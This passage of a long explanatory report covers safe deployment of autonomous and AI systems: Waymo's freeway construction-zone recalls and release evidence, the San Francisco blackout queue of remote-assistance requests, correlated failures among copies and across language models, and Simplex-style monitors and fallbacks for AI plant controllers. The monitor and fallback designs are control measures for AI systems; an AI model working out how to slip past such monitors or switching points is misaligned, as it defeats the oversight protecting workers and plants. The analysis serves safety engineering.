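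On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone that month and that police chased it (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo stopped all freeway driving on May 19.

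In April, the company had treated the problem as local, which was understandable because all six cars had missed closures in one city. But cars in other cities ran the same kind of software, and a fault in shared software is a reason to stop using it everywhere until engineers know the cause.

### The fix, the return and the second stop

Waymo's safety board decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles. The recall was a formal notice of a safety defect and did not require any car to visit a garage. According to NHTSA, new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help.

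Waymo began installing the software on June 16, started to resume freeway driving on June 25 and finished the installation on June 29. News reports put the return about a month later. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported on July 29 that the rides were coming back. The June 25 date may refer to driving without public passengers, which would have been a sensible extra stage.

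The incursions continued after the new software. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more between October 1 and November 6 and three on November 9.

| Date | Place | Cars in closed lanes or zones | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Phoenix | 6 | Restricted freeway driving in Phoenix |
| May 18 | Bay Area | 7 | Stopped all freeway driving, then changed the software |
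| October 1 to November 6 | Several incidents | 8 | Narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on November 6 |
| November 9 | US 101 near Burlingame, California | 3 | Added limits, then stopped all freeway driving |

Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the federal filing, is the source for the limits of November 6. Three days later, on November 9, more cars drove into a zone marked with cones. According to Rivers, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on November 10 and went briefly onto the shoulder. That incident is apparently not among the eleven, which end on November 9, and its omission may explain why press accounts of the month differ.

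On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also stopped freeway driving in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that freeways had been open in five of the company's 13 operating areas.

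Waymo may have started its national pause before California's order, although most reports present the pause as a response to it. Tiền Phong reports that the company added limits on November 10 and 11 and had an interim remedy on every affected car by November 11. The order still matters because Waymo decided for itself when the June fix was good enough, and it can't do that again in California. As of November 30, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

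### Switching off one kind of road

Withdrawing freeway driving worked well both times. Waymo turned it off as a software team would turn off a feature flag, and the cars continued on ordinary streets, where they provide over half a million trips a week. Some riders had longer journeys, but few physical systems can give up their most dangerous task with so little disruption.

California had only recently gained the power to do the same. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a company's permit, so in 2023 it negotiated a voluntary cut in the fleet of Waymo's rival Cruise. Since April 28, 2026, the DMV has been able to restrict the number of cars, the area, the type of road, the weather or the hours, or to require a human in the car. A regulator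 that can only shut a company down will probably hesitate over a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. With a smaller penalty available, the DMV acted two days after the Burlingame incident.

Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the eleven autumn incidents, and the June filing lists none from the thirteen before them. This is weak evidence that such incidents are harmless, because by the rule of three, 24 incursions without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as about one in eight. The true limit may be higher, because the incursions weren't independent. Fifteen of the 24 happened on three days, and the three cars near Burlingame entered the same closure.

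### Evidence for a safe return

The June filing describes what the new software changed but gives no test results or passing score. A better release criterion would have been based on how rarely the fault appeared.

From the launch to May 18 there were 187 days, and incursions happened on three of them, or about one day in 62. Suppose the new software had fixed nothing and the cars drove as much as before. The chance of *t* days without an incursion would then be about

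e^(−*t*/62)

If the fault had not been repaired, a nine-day trial, the time between the first installation and the return, would have had an 87% chance of passing without the fault appearing. Even over the 98 days from June 25 to October 1, that chance would have been about 21%. To be 95% sure of seeing the fault, Waymo would have needed about 187 days, as long as the whole first rollout. The calculation is rough because the number of freeway trips changed, and more trips would have exposed the fault sooner, but it suggests that driving and waiting for the fault to appear was a poor test.

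Counting closures would have been better than counting days or miles. A car that never meets a closed lane provides no evidence about how it handles one, and several cars passing the same closure provide little more evidence than one car. To rule out failure at more than 1% of closures, Waymo needed about 300 different closures without an incursion. California's new rules require 50,000 test miles in each phase before a company can offer an ordinary robotaxi service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). If a car met a closure every 500 miles, it would meet only 100 in that distance, and even if it passed them all without an incursion, its failure rate could still be 3%.

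Waymo could have gathered much of this evidence without putting road crews at risk:

- Engineers could replay the 13 known incursions in simulation, with the cones, signs and traffic rearranged. A version that fails any of these should not return, but passing them may only show that the engineers repaired the cases they knew about.
- Human drivers could take cars past several hundred closures while the software ran in shadow mode. This suits the recognition problem, because the lane is closed whatever the software predicts.
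- The software also has to choose between hazards, and shadow mode can't show the results of its choices. For that, Waymo needed live tests with a specialist ready to take the wheel, which it told CBS News it would continue during the current ban.

The gate should have covered the outcome, cars driving into closures, as well as the causes already found. In Phoenix the cars missed ramp signs, in the Bay Area they drove between cones, and in the autumn, according to Tiền Phong, they misjudged lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. These may be several faults with the same result, so fixing one doesn't ensure that the cars will handle the next closure safely.

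A written stop rule would have helped even if the new software had passed. At least eight Waymo cars entered closed lanes over five weeks before the company restricted freeway driving. A rule that stopped all of Waymo's freeway driving after one incursion would have prevented ten of the eleven autumn incidents, if Waymo had noticed the first one immediately.

Such a strict rule makes sense for a fleet that has just returned from a recall for driving into closed lanes, because one more incursion is strong evidence that the repair has failed. Later, it is fair to compare the fleet's rate with the human one, since people make this mistake too and a large fleet will eventually make it however good its software is. Yet Waymo added freeways in Austin in September.

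### School buses, floodwater and the speed of a fix

Waymo's other recalls show how it chooses between immediate limits and gradual software updates. The table lists six from 2025 and 2026.

| Filed | Vehicles | Fault | Known events | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | At least 7 low-speed crashes, no injuries | New software, on every car by late December 2024 |
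| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while a school bus was still stopped | 12 citations, no collisions | New software in steps over 12 days |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for deep floodwater on faster roads but did not stop | One empty car drove on | Limits on the whole fleet that day |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | 13 incursions | Freeways off, then new software |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 11 incursions, no collisions | Freeways off |
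| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off when traffic hid the officer who had stopped it | 1 collision | New software, complete by November 6 |

The details of the barrier recall come from NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*.

Waymo's staged release failed to catch the school-bus fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it and make the car drive on. Waymo extended the release to most of its fleet over about four weeks, and the first known violation came about a week later, on September 22.

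Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix between November 5 and 17. The filing mentions no rollback to the version used before August 20, although Google normally rolls back first and investigates later. The older version may have had faults too, but cars were still getting citations on November 14, while the company was installing the fix across the fleet.

That update doesn't seem to have been enough. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's school district counted at least five violations after it. In November 2026, federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

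Waymo acted much faster on floods. On April 20, 2026, an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted its entire fleet that same day, using weather controls and map changes to avoid faster roads that might flood. This was a fast path, which is a release channel that reaches every machine at once and bypasses the stages.

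Releasing a change quickly is easier to justify for a limit on driving than for new software. Keeping cars off a road removes a task they already do badly, whereas new driving software can introduce a fault everywhere at once, as the August 2025 release could have done without stages. Limits still carry some risk. A car that stops when it is unsure can block a street, as many Waymos did during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025. Limits can also be too narrow. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May, after the flood limits were in place, because its cars were entering flooded streets.

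For school buses, Waymo could have combined the two methods by keeping cars away from school routes at bus times as soon as it noticed the pattern, then lifting that limit only as the corrected software was shown to work. Withdrawing a capability quickly is usually safe, and it makes sense to restore it in stages.

### Why a good average does not settle a specific fault

Waymo's overall safety record improved throughout this period. In December 2025, BGR reported that, by Waymo's own figures, its cars had 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 91% fewer with serious injuries. By June 2026, Waymo put those reductions at 82% and 95%. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, in the Los Angeles Times, also describes a falling crash rate per million miles, although accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew.

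The 24 incursions don't affect the injury figures, because none caused an injury. Even if one in 24 incursions ended with a car seriously injuring a worker, Waymo would still have about 85% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. At that rate, there would still be a 36% chance of seeing no serious injuries in 24 incursions. Eleven incursions in 40 days amount to about 100 a year, so the rate would add about four serious crashes a year to the roughly two Waymo would otherwise have at its recent pace of 50 million miles a quarter. Human drivers would have about 43 over the same distance.

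The average also comes mostly from miles driven in other conditions. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Baron at the launch that miles at low speeds don't necessarily predict what happens at high speeds.

Waymo's average is still a strong argument against taking its cars off the road altogether, since many of its passengers would then ride with human drivers, who crash more often. Some passengers may switch to human drivers for freeway trips even under the current ban, and the DMV should take that into account. But comparing Waymo with human drivers on freeways requires freeway crash rates, including the risk to road crews, which can't be worked out from an average based mostly on city driving.

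## Which failures appear only when many copies run at once?

Injury rates per mile treat each car as a separate case, so they can miss failures that depend on how many cars are on the road together. One such failure happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and traffic lights went dark.

### San Francisco's blackout

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. During one power outage, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which the company published three days later. But requests for confirmation came in faster than the staff could answer them, and cars stood waiting at intersections.

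At a hearing in January, Waymo refused to tell California's regulator how many of its robotaxis had stalled in the blackout, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed in a filing that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in some reports is the number of stops, not cars. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had other causes, such as traffic jams. In the rest, at least 63 in all, crews had to retrieve the car by hand.

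According to the filing, the surge began at about 5 p.m., roughly four hours into the outage. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. But at a city hearing in March 2026, the head of San Francisco's emergency department said that problems with the cars began almost immediately after the outage began. The Voice of San Francisco reports that her staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says that at least three cars got in the way of emergency crews. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

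Waymo had introduced the confirmation procedure as a precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right, and the usual tests would have missed the problem because each car behaved roughly as its designers intended. Waiting for advice is a reasonable safe state for one car, but hundreds of cars waiting at once can block a city.

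### A queue that a small fleet never forms

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,500 cars, the remote staff can answer 50 requests a minute. In normal traffic each car sends one request an hour, or 25 a minute across the fleet (1,500 / 60), and the staff keep up. In a blackout each car sends a request after every five minutes of driving. The fleet then sends 300 requests a minute, which overloads the staff and leaves 250 more cars waiting after the first minute.

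The queue eventually stops growing, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It settles when the cars still moving send only 50 requests a minute, which takes 250 cars. The other 1,250 are standing still. The average wait is

wait = (cars / answers per minute) − driving time between requests

or 1,500 / 50 − 5 = 25 minutes. Half the fleet would be standing still within about five minutes of the start, so an operator who takes an hour to suspend the service is far too late.

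A pilot with 200 cars and the same staff would send at most 40 requests a minute and form no lasting queue, even in the same blackout. Nobody could extrapolate from that result, because the pilot would have no failures to count. The queue would appear if the operator cut staff in proportion to the number of cars, but a company is more likely to staff a new service generously.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can give 140 a minute. If each of the 829 cars from the blackout sent a request every five minutes, they would send about 166 a minute, more than all the agents could handle. The 30 seconds and the five minutes are guesses, and the 829 cars were probably not all on the road at once, but it evidently doesn't take an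 extraordinary surge to overwhelm a staff of that size.

Hiring enough remote staff for the worst hour is expensive, since most of them would normally have nothing to do. Waymo has mainly tried to reduce requests instead. Its managers now get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and they can mark a region as blacked out. Waymo's director of product management told the March hearing that cars in a marked region don't need to contact remote staff at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). If this removed 90% of the requests in the example, the staff could handle the remaining 30 a minute.

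When the software requested confirmation, a remote worker gave a second opinion on the crossing. The fix removes much of that safeguard from every car in the region at once. If the software misjudges a certain kind of dark intersection, many cars could now make the same mistake at the same time. The fix should have its own staged release, although it won't be tested live until the next large blackout.

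### The same average, on different days

Many copies can fail together because staff are overloaded, or because a shared cause stops them directly. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in the roads of Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. Gioino (2026) reports that Beijing suspended new approvals a few weeks later.

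An average failure rate doesn't show how many copies will fail at once. Suppose 1,000 factories each have a controller that fails on one day in 1,000. The expected number of failures is one a day, whatever the cause. If the controllers fail independently, most days bring at most two failures, and a day with ten or more comes about once in 25,000 years. If they all fail from a shared cause, all 1,000 stop together on one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other days. A repair company with ten crews could handle the independent failures but would be overwhelmed when all the controllers stopped together.

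Partial dependence matters too. If each pair of controllers has a correlation ρ between their failures, then

variance of daily failures = *Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

where *N* is the number of controllers and *p* the chance that one fails on a given day. With 1,000 controllers, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance 11 times larger. With ten controllers, it adds 9%, which nobody would notice in a pilot.

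Reliability engineers have a simple way to include shared causes, the beta-factor model. It divides a component's chance of failure *p* into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable the whole group, and the rest comes from the component's own faults. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a software manual, explains, the model assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. If a plant has *n* controllers and needs only one of them to work, the chance of losing them all is about

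[(1 − β)*p*]ⁿ + β*p*

With *p* = 0.001, this gives:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that two controllers both fail | Chance that three all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 5% | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even at 5%, the third controller is almost worthless. It protects against coincidences, and coincidences are no longer the main danger.

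The hard part is deciding which components belong to one group. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, looks for components that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A robotaxi fleet in one city is similar in all four, and its cars also share software and remote staff. For copies of one AI model, β is probably well above 5% because every copy has the same design faults. It's below 100% because the copies meet different situations and some failures come from hardware. The blackout was an intermediate case, since many cars kept moving.

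A shared cause of failure also weakens the evidence from a canary release. If ten controllers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any day, and their failures are independent, there is a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure in 100 days. If a shared cause makes all ten fail together, the chance is about 10%, because the ten controllers reveal no more than one would. By the rule of three, a team needs 3,000 days without a failure, more than eight years, to be 95% confident that a shared cause strikes on no more than one day in 1,000, however many controllers it runs.

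### How often different models make the same mistake

Using more than one AI model helps only if the models fail on different occasions, and researchers have recently measured how often they do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 language models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

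Random choice is a weak comparison, however, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allow for this by estimating how tempting each option is to other models. Across 38 recent models and ten sets of questions, pairs of models still shared wrong answers more often than those estimates predicted. The excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing had the fewest patterns in common, so comparing writing patterns may help in choosing a second model. They have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.

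One way to express the overlap is as an effective number of models:

effective number = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

where ρ is now the average correlation between the models' errors. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.285 among seven models, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, the correlation is 0.77. At that level three models are worth about 1.2, and no number of models is worth more than 1.3.

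These figures vary a lot with the task and the scoring. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found positive correlations among models from six companies on 41 questions, but the size of the effect was unstable. Taking a majority vote doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option and could outvote those that were right.

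*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers worked separately on the same missile-defence program. AI coding agents wrote 48 versions, using different models and programming languages, and each was run on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Adding a second supplier doesn't remove that cause if both suppliers work from the same specification.

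Even so, diversity was useful. When Ron and colleagues let three versions vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million cases. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when one model had written all the programs. A second model is therefore worth having, but a safety calculation that treats its failures as independent will greatly overestimate the benefit.

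Having different suppliers is weak evidence that two models will fail in different ways. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that suppliers train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks. An operator can learn more by running both models on the same difficult cases and counting the failures they share.

Voting also requires several models for every decision. A fleet operator might prefer to run one model in half its cars and another in the rest. Suppose each model fails on one day in 1,000, stopping every car that runs it, and when one fails there is a 40% chance that the other fails the same day. The whole fleet then stops once in 2,500 days instead of once in 1,000, but half of it stops about once in 830 days. The average number of stopped cars is unchanged. The split is worthwhile if the city can cope with half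 the fleet stopped in the road but not all of it. The same reasoning applies to a cap on one model's share of a market.

### Crowded canaries and rehearsed disasters

A canary can reveal some of these failures if its designers put the copies close together. A random 1% of electric-car chargers is spread too thinly to strain any one cable. If the company instead updates every charger in one small neighbourhood, which may still be under 1% of the total, engineers will see whether the chargers all start at midnight and overload the local transformer. They still won't see what a million chargers would do to the national grid.

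If cars with the old and new software share remote staff, a new version that sends twice as many requests slows down both groups, which may hide the difference between them. Engineers can still detect the problem by counting requests per car, or by giving each group its own staff.

The operator can test the human back-up at full load without putting anyone at risk. It can generate requests at the rate expected in a blackout while the cars are parked in their depots, and measure how long staff take to answer. The test should include the hotline for emergency services. At the March hearing, a city supervisor contrasted the 30 seconds a new state law requires with the 50 minutes officials had described.

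Some experts want drills to go further. Koopman suggested mock disasters at Waymo's test sites involving city officials, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Two months before the blackout, law professor Matthew Wansley co-wrote a paper arguing that regulators should require simulated emergencies, Smart Cities Dive reports. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that "California loses power all the time," so a blackout was an obvious emergency to include.

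A drill has to combine a flood of requests to remote staff with power and mobile network failures, or it will be too easy. On the day of the blackout, Waymo's own facilities had lost power by about 3 p.m. Some experts also suspected that failing mobile networks had cut the cars off from remote staff, although Waymo blames the backlog of requests.

Drills cover only the causes someone has thought of. An operator can partly address this by rehearsing the result instead, with every car in a city stopped for an unknown reason and no remote help available. In December, crews had to retrieve at least 63 cars, and tow-truck operators said the work took hours. Retrieving all 829 would have been about 13 times as much work. An operator that can't clear that many cars in an acceptable time has a reason to cap its fleet, even if it doesn't know what might stop them all.

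## How is AI given control of plants, power systems and robots that cannot simply be switched off?

Some machines become more dangerous after they stop, unlike a stalled robotaxi, which stays where it is until a crew can tow it away. A nuclear reactor still produces about 6% of its full heat just after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling. A chemical reaction continues in its vessel after the controller crashes. Because switching off machines like these can do harm, engineers have to design a safe state beforehand.

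An operator can cut a machine's power or freeze its last command. The illustrations below show how either can go wrong.

| Machine | If the power goes off | If the last command stays in force | A possible safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heated reaction vessel | The reaction continues without cooling | Cooling stays the same while the reaction speeds up | Cooling valve open, supply of ingredients shut |
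| Battery that balances a power grid | The grid suddenly loses supply | The battery keeps discharging after the shortage ends | A local rule that follows the grid's frequency |
| Walking robot | It falls | It falls, because balancing takes constant correction | Sitting or crouching |
| Robot arm pressing on a person | It may drop its load | It keeps pressing | A slow retreat, then brakes |

Some safe states need special hardware, such as a spring that opens a cooling valve when the power fails. Which state is safe also depends on the situation, since a robot can safely sit down on an empty factory floor but not halfway up a staircase.

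### A simple controller behind the AI

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described Simplex, a way to use a controller that nobody can fully verify. This advanced controller, here the AI, runs the machine most of the time, and a much simpler, verified controller is the backup. A monitor tracks the machine's condition and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine within its limits. Engineers then have to prove that the monitor and the simple controller are safe, but they don't have to prove that the AI is.

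The monitor has to switch early enough to allow for delays:

switching point = hard limit − fastest rise × (time between checks + time to switch + time for the fallback to work)

The vessel from the discussion of reversible actions normally runs at 60°C, spoils its batch at 80°C and warms by 2°C a minute without cooling. If the monitor checks it once a minute, switching takes a minute and cooling takes two more to work, the vessel can warm for four minutes before cooling takes effect. The simple controller must therefore take over at 80 − 2 × 4 = 72°C, which leaves the AI 12 degrees above the normal temperature to work in. If the AI can also add an ingredient that makes the vessel warm by 6°C a minute, the switching point falls to 80 − 6 × 4 = 56°C. This is below the normal temperature, so the simple controller would have to run the vessel all the time. The engineers would need faster checks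 and cooling, or a narrower pipe to slow the flow of the ingredient.

Walking robots allow even less time to respond. If a robot's centre of mass is about a metre above its feet, an uncorrected lean of one degree grows to roughly ten degrees within a second, which is too fast for a human with a remote control to serve as a fallback.

Simplex also fails if no simple controller can do the job. This is common, because companies have most reason to install a learning controller where conventional ones have failed. And if the monitor and the AI use the same faulty thermometer, neither will react to the real temperature, which is a correlated failure inside a single machine.

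This arrangement also helps with staged rollout, because the monitor can record each switch to the simple controller as a near miss. A canary release can then show whether a new version triggers more switches than the old one. As with other early indicators, a low count is weaker evidence than a high one.

### Two valves on a distillation column

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber in Yokkaichi, Japan. One of its distillation columns separates butadiene, a raw material for the rubber, from liquids with similar boiling points. Conventional automation could not keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. The company replaced this manual control with an AI from Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of industrial control systems.

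Yokogawa (2022) describes the first trial, and Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a trade report that Yokogawa sponsored, adds an ENEOS manager's account. The introduction had five stages:

1. Starting in August 2020, the companies built a simulator of the column. The AI learned there by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and favouring those that score well.
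2. Engineers checked the AI's choices against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then against live data. If they found its behaviour hard to explain, or its energy savings unclear, they went back to training.
3. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommended valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's ordinary control system.
4. From January 17 to February 21, 2022, the AI set the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks, which automatically block dangerous operations, stayed active. The companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned, and operators could switch it off.
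5. After a maintenance shutdown, the AI went back to work. The companies formally adopted it in March 2023, and it has now run for more than four years.

In the third stage, a person could still reject each of the AI's settings, but the companies could see how the column responded to the accepted ones, which shadow mode can't show. They could not see what the rejected settings would have done, but that evidence is probably unnecessary if the AI's limits also rule those settings out.

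In the 35-day trial, operators never had to take over from the AI, and every product met its specification. Yokogawa (2023) reports that over the following year the AI handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C and used 40% less steam than manual control. These are the companies' own results.

By the rule of three, 35 days without a takeover are consistent with needing one as often as every 12 days. Four trouble-free years are much better evidence, but they are still consistent with a serious problem every 16 months. That rate may be acceptable for a spoiled batch but not for an explosion, so the interlocks matter more than the AI's record. The ENEOS manager similarly said that the AI was never the only safety barrier.

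The four years also cover more than one version. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story, reports that a new, more stable version started in April 2022. The 2023 announcement emphasises that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during maintenance. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but an assessor would want to know how much of the record comes from the version now running.

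According to the customer story, operators phoned a colleague several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't expected. Evidently they left it running. The calls suggest that the absence of takeovers depended partly on what the operators thought they were allowed to do. Phoning first also delays the decision to stop the AI, which matters for safety. It would be better to tell operators in advance that they can stop it without asking.

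The fallback is ordinary control with operators setting the two valves, a skill they can lose. The AI makes one adjustment every 15 minutes, so in four years it has made about 140,000 that operators would once have made. Hilton's advice to practise rollbacks every few weeks applies here too. Operators could run the column by hand for one shift a month, although this would use more steam.

### From advice to control in Google's data centres

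In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced an AI that advised data centre operators on how to cool the servers with less energy. DeepMind claimed a 40% cut in the cooling bill. Two years later, Google let an AI control the cooling directly at several sites, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

The operators had asked for this change because, although they found the advice useful, carrying it out took too much effort and supervision (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

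Every five minutes, the AI receives readings from thousands of sensors. It predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, discards any combinations it has low confidence in, and picks the most efficient one that meets the operators' safety rules. The AI runs in the cloud and sends its instructions to the data centre, where a local control system checks them against a second set of rules before acting on them.

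The fallback resembles Simplex. If the AI breaks a safety rule, the system automatically moves to a neutral state, gradually enough that the equipment doesn't change suddenly. Operators can also switch from AI control to the site's conventional rules at any time. Those rules already cooled the building adequately, though less efficiently, so Google had a proven fallback from the start. They also run on site, so the cooling can continue if the connection to the cloud fails.

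Google also limited the range of settings the AI could choose from, and accepted smaller savings in return. Gamble and Gao report that the improvement over past performance rose from 12% when autonomous control began to about 30% nine months later. These are Google's own figures. They may use a different baseline from the 40% figure from the advice stage, so the difference between them doesn't show how much of the savings Google gave up.

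The company planned to widen the limits as the technology matured. This is a staged rollout in which each stage allows more extreme actions instead of adding more sites, like raising the dose in a drug trial. It suits a one-of-a-kind plant. But a clean record inside the old limits is weak evidence of what will happen outside them. One operator was amazed that the AI had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal. This saved energy, but each widening of the limits allows new surprises, so each should have its own observation period.

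### What nine government agencies ask for

In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from the United States and six allied countries, published voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. It covers operational technology, the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes such as water treatment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) asks operators to:

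- make sure that every process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control
- set thresholds of performance and safety below which the system returns to non-AI control
- limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop
- write procedures for bypassing or replacing the AI, and include them in emergency plans
- keep staff able to run equipment manually and to check the AI against other sensors

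It adds that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. New systems should be tested first on separate equipment, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the live plant.

The ENEOS and Google systems fit most of this guidance, although both removed the human who had approved each action. The guidance asks operators to limit such control but does not forbid it. How much a human can usefully approve depends on how often the system acts. The ENEOS column needed 96 decisions a day, which operators could manage. Google's AI makes 288 a day, each involving a whole cooling system, and operators had found even its earlier recommendations too much work. A grid battery that adjusts its output every four seconds would make 21,600 a day. People can set the battery's limits, choose the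 fallback and decide when to use the AI, but they can't check individual actions. CISA warns that problems with active AI control can escalate before operators notice.

Many of the uses CISA lists are more limited. Predictive models warn of equipment faults or recommend maintenance, and some local controllers run small models for tasks such as balancing loads. Suppliers now build models that predict changes in frequency into power grid systems. Shadow mode is better suited to testing such predictions than to testing a controller that acts on them.

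The guidance lets each operator choose the thresholds. That is sensible for agencies that cover both dams and chemical plants, but an operator could set a threshold too close to the danger and still follow the advice. The guidance would be stronger if the agencies asked operators to show that the fallback has time to work, as in the Simplex calculation, and to rehearse it under full load.

### Updating the skills of a robot

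Robots pose a different problem for a canary release, because one robot arm can't follow two versions at once. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process for separately updating a robot's skills, such as grasping or placing an object.

The system first registers a new skill without activating it. It then checks that the rest of the robot's software can still call the skill and that the existing safety rules cover everything the skill can do. It also checks that the skill behaves much like the old version, for example in how often it retries, and that the robot can still stop safely and restore the old version if the new one fails. This last check is the most valuable addition to ordinary software practice, because it means a skill can't be released unless it can be rolled back.

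A skill that passes goes into an isolated simulation with added noise and faults. It then runs in shadow mode, acting in a parallel simulator because there is only one arm. The skill must then be approved before activation, and approval can depend on the setting. The same grasping skill might get full approval in simulation, conditional approval on a real robot and none near people. Monitoring continues after activation, and the system can restore the old skill or restrict the new one to less risky places.

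Qin and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm, using 18 useful upgrades and 24 faulty ones. The initial checks accepted all the useful upgrades and blocked 18 of the faulty ones. The six they missed had mild faults, which later stages could still catch. A second experiment compared three ways of handling upgrades over six rounds, repeated 15 times.

| Result in the final round | No upgrades | Every upgrade installed immediately | Staged upgrades |
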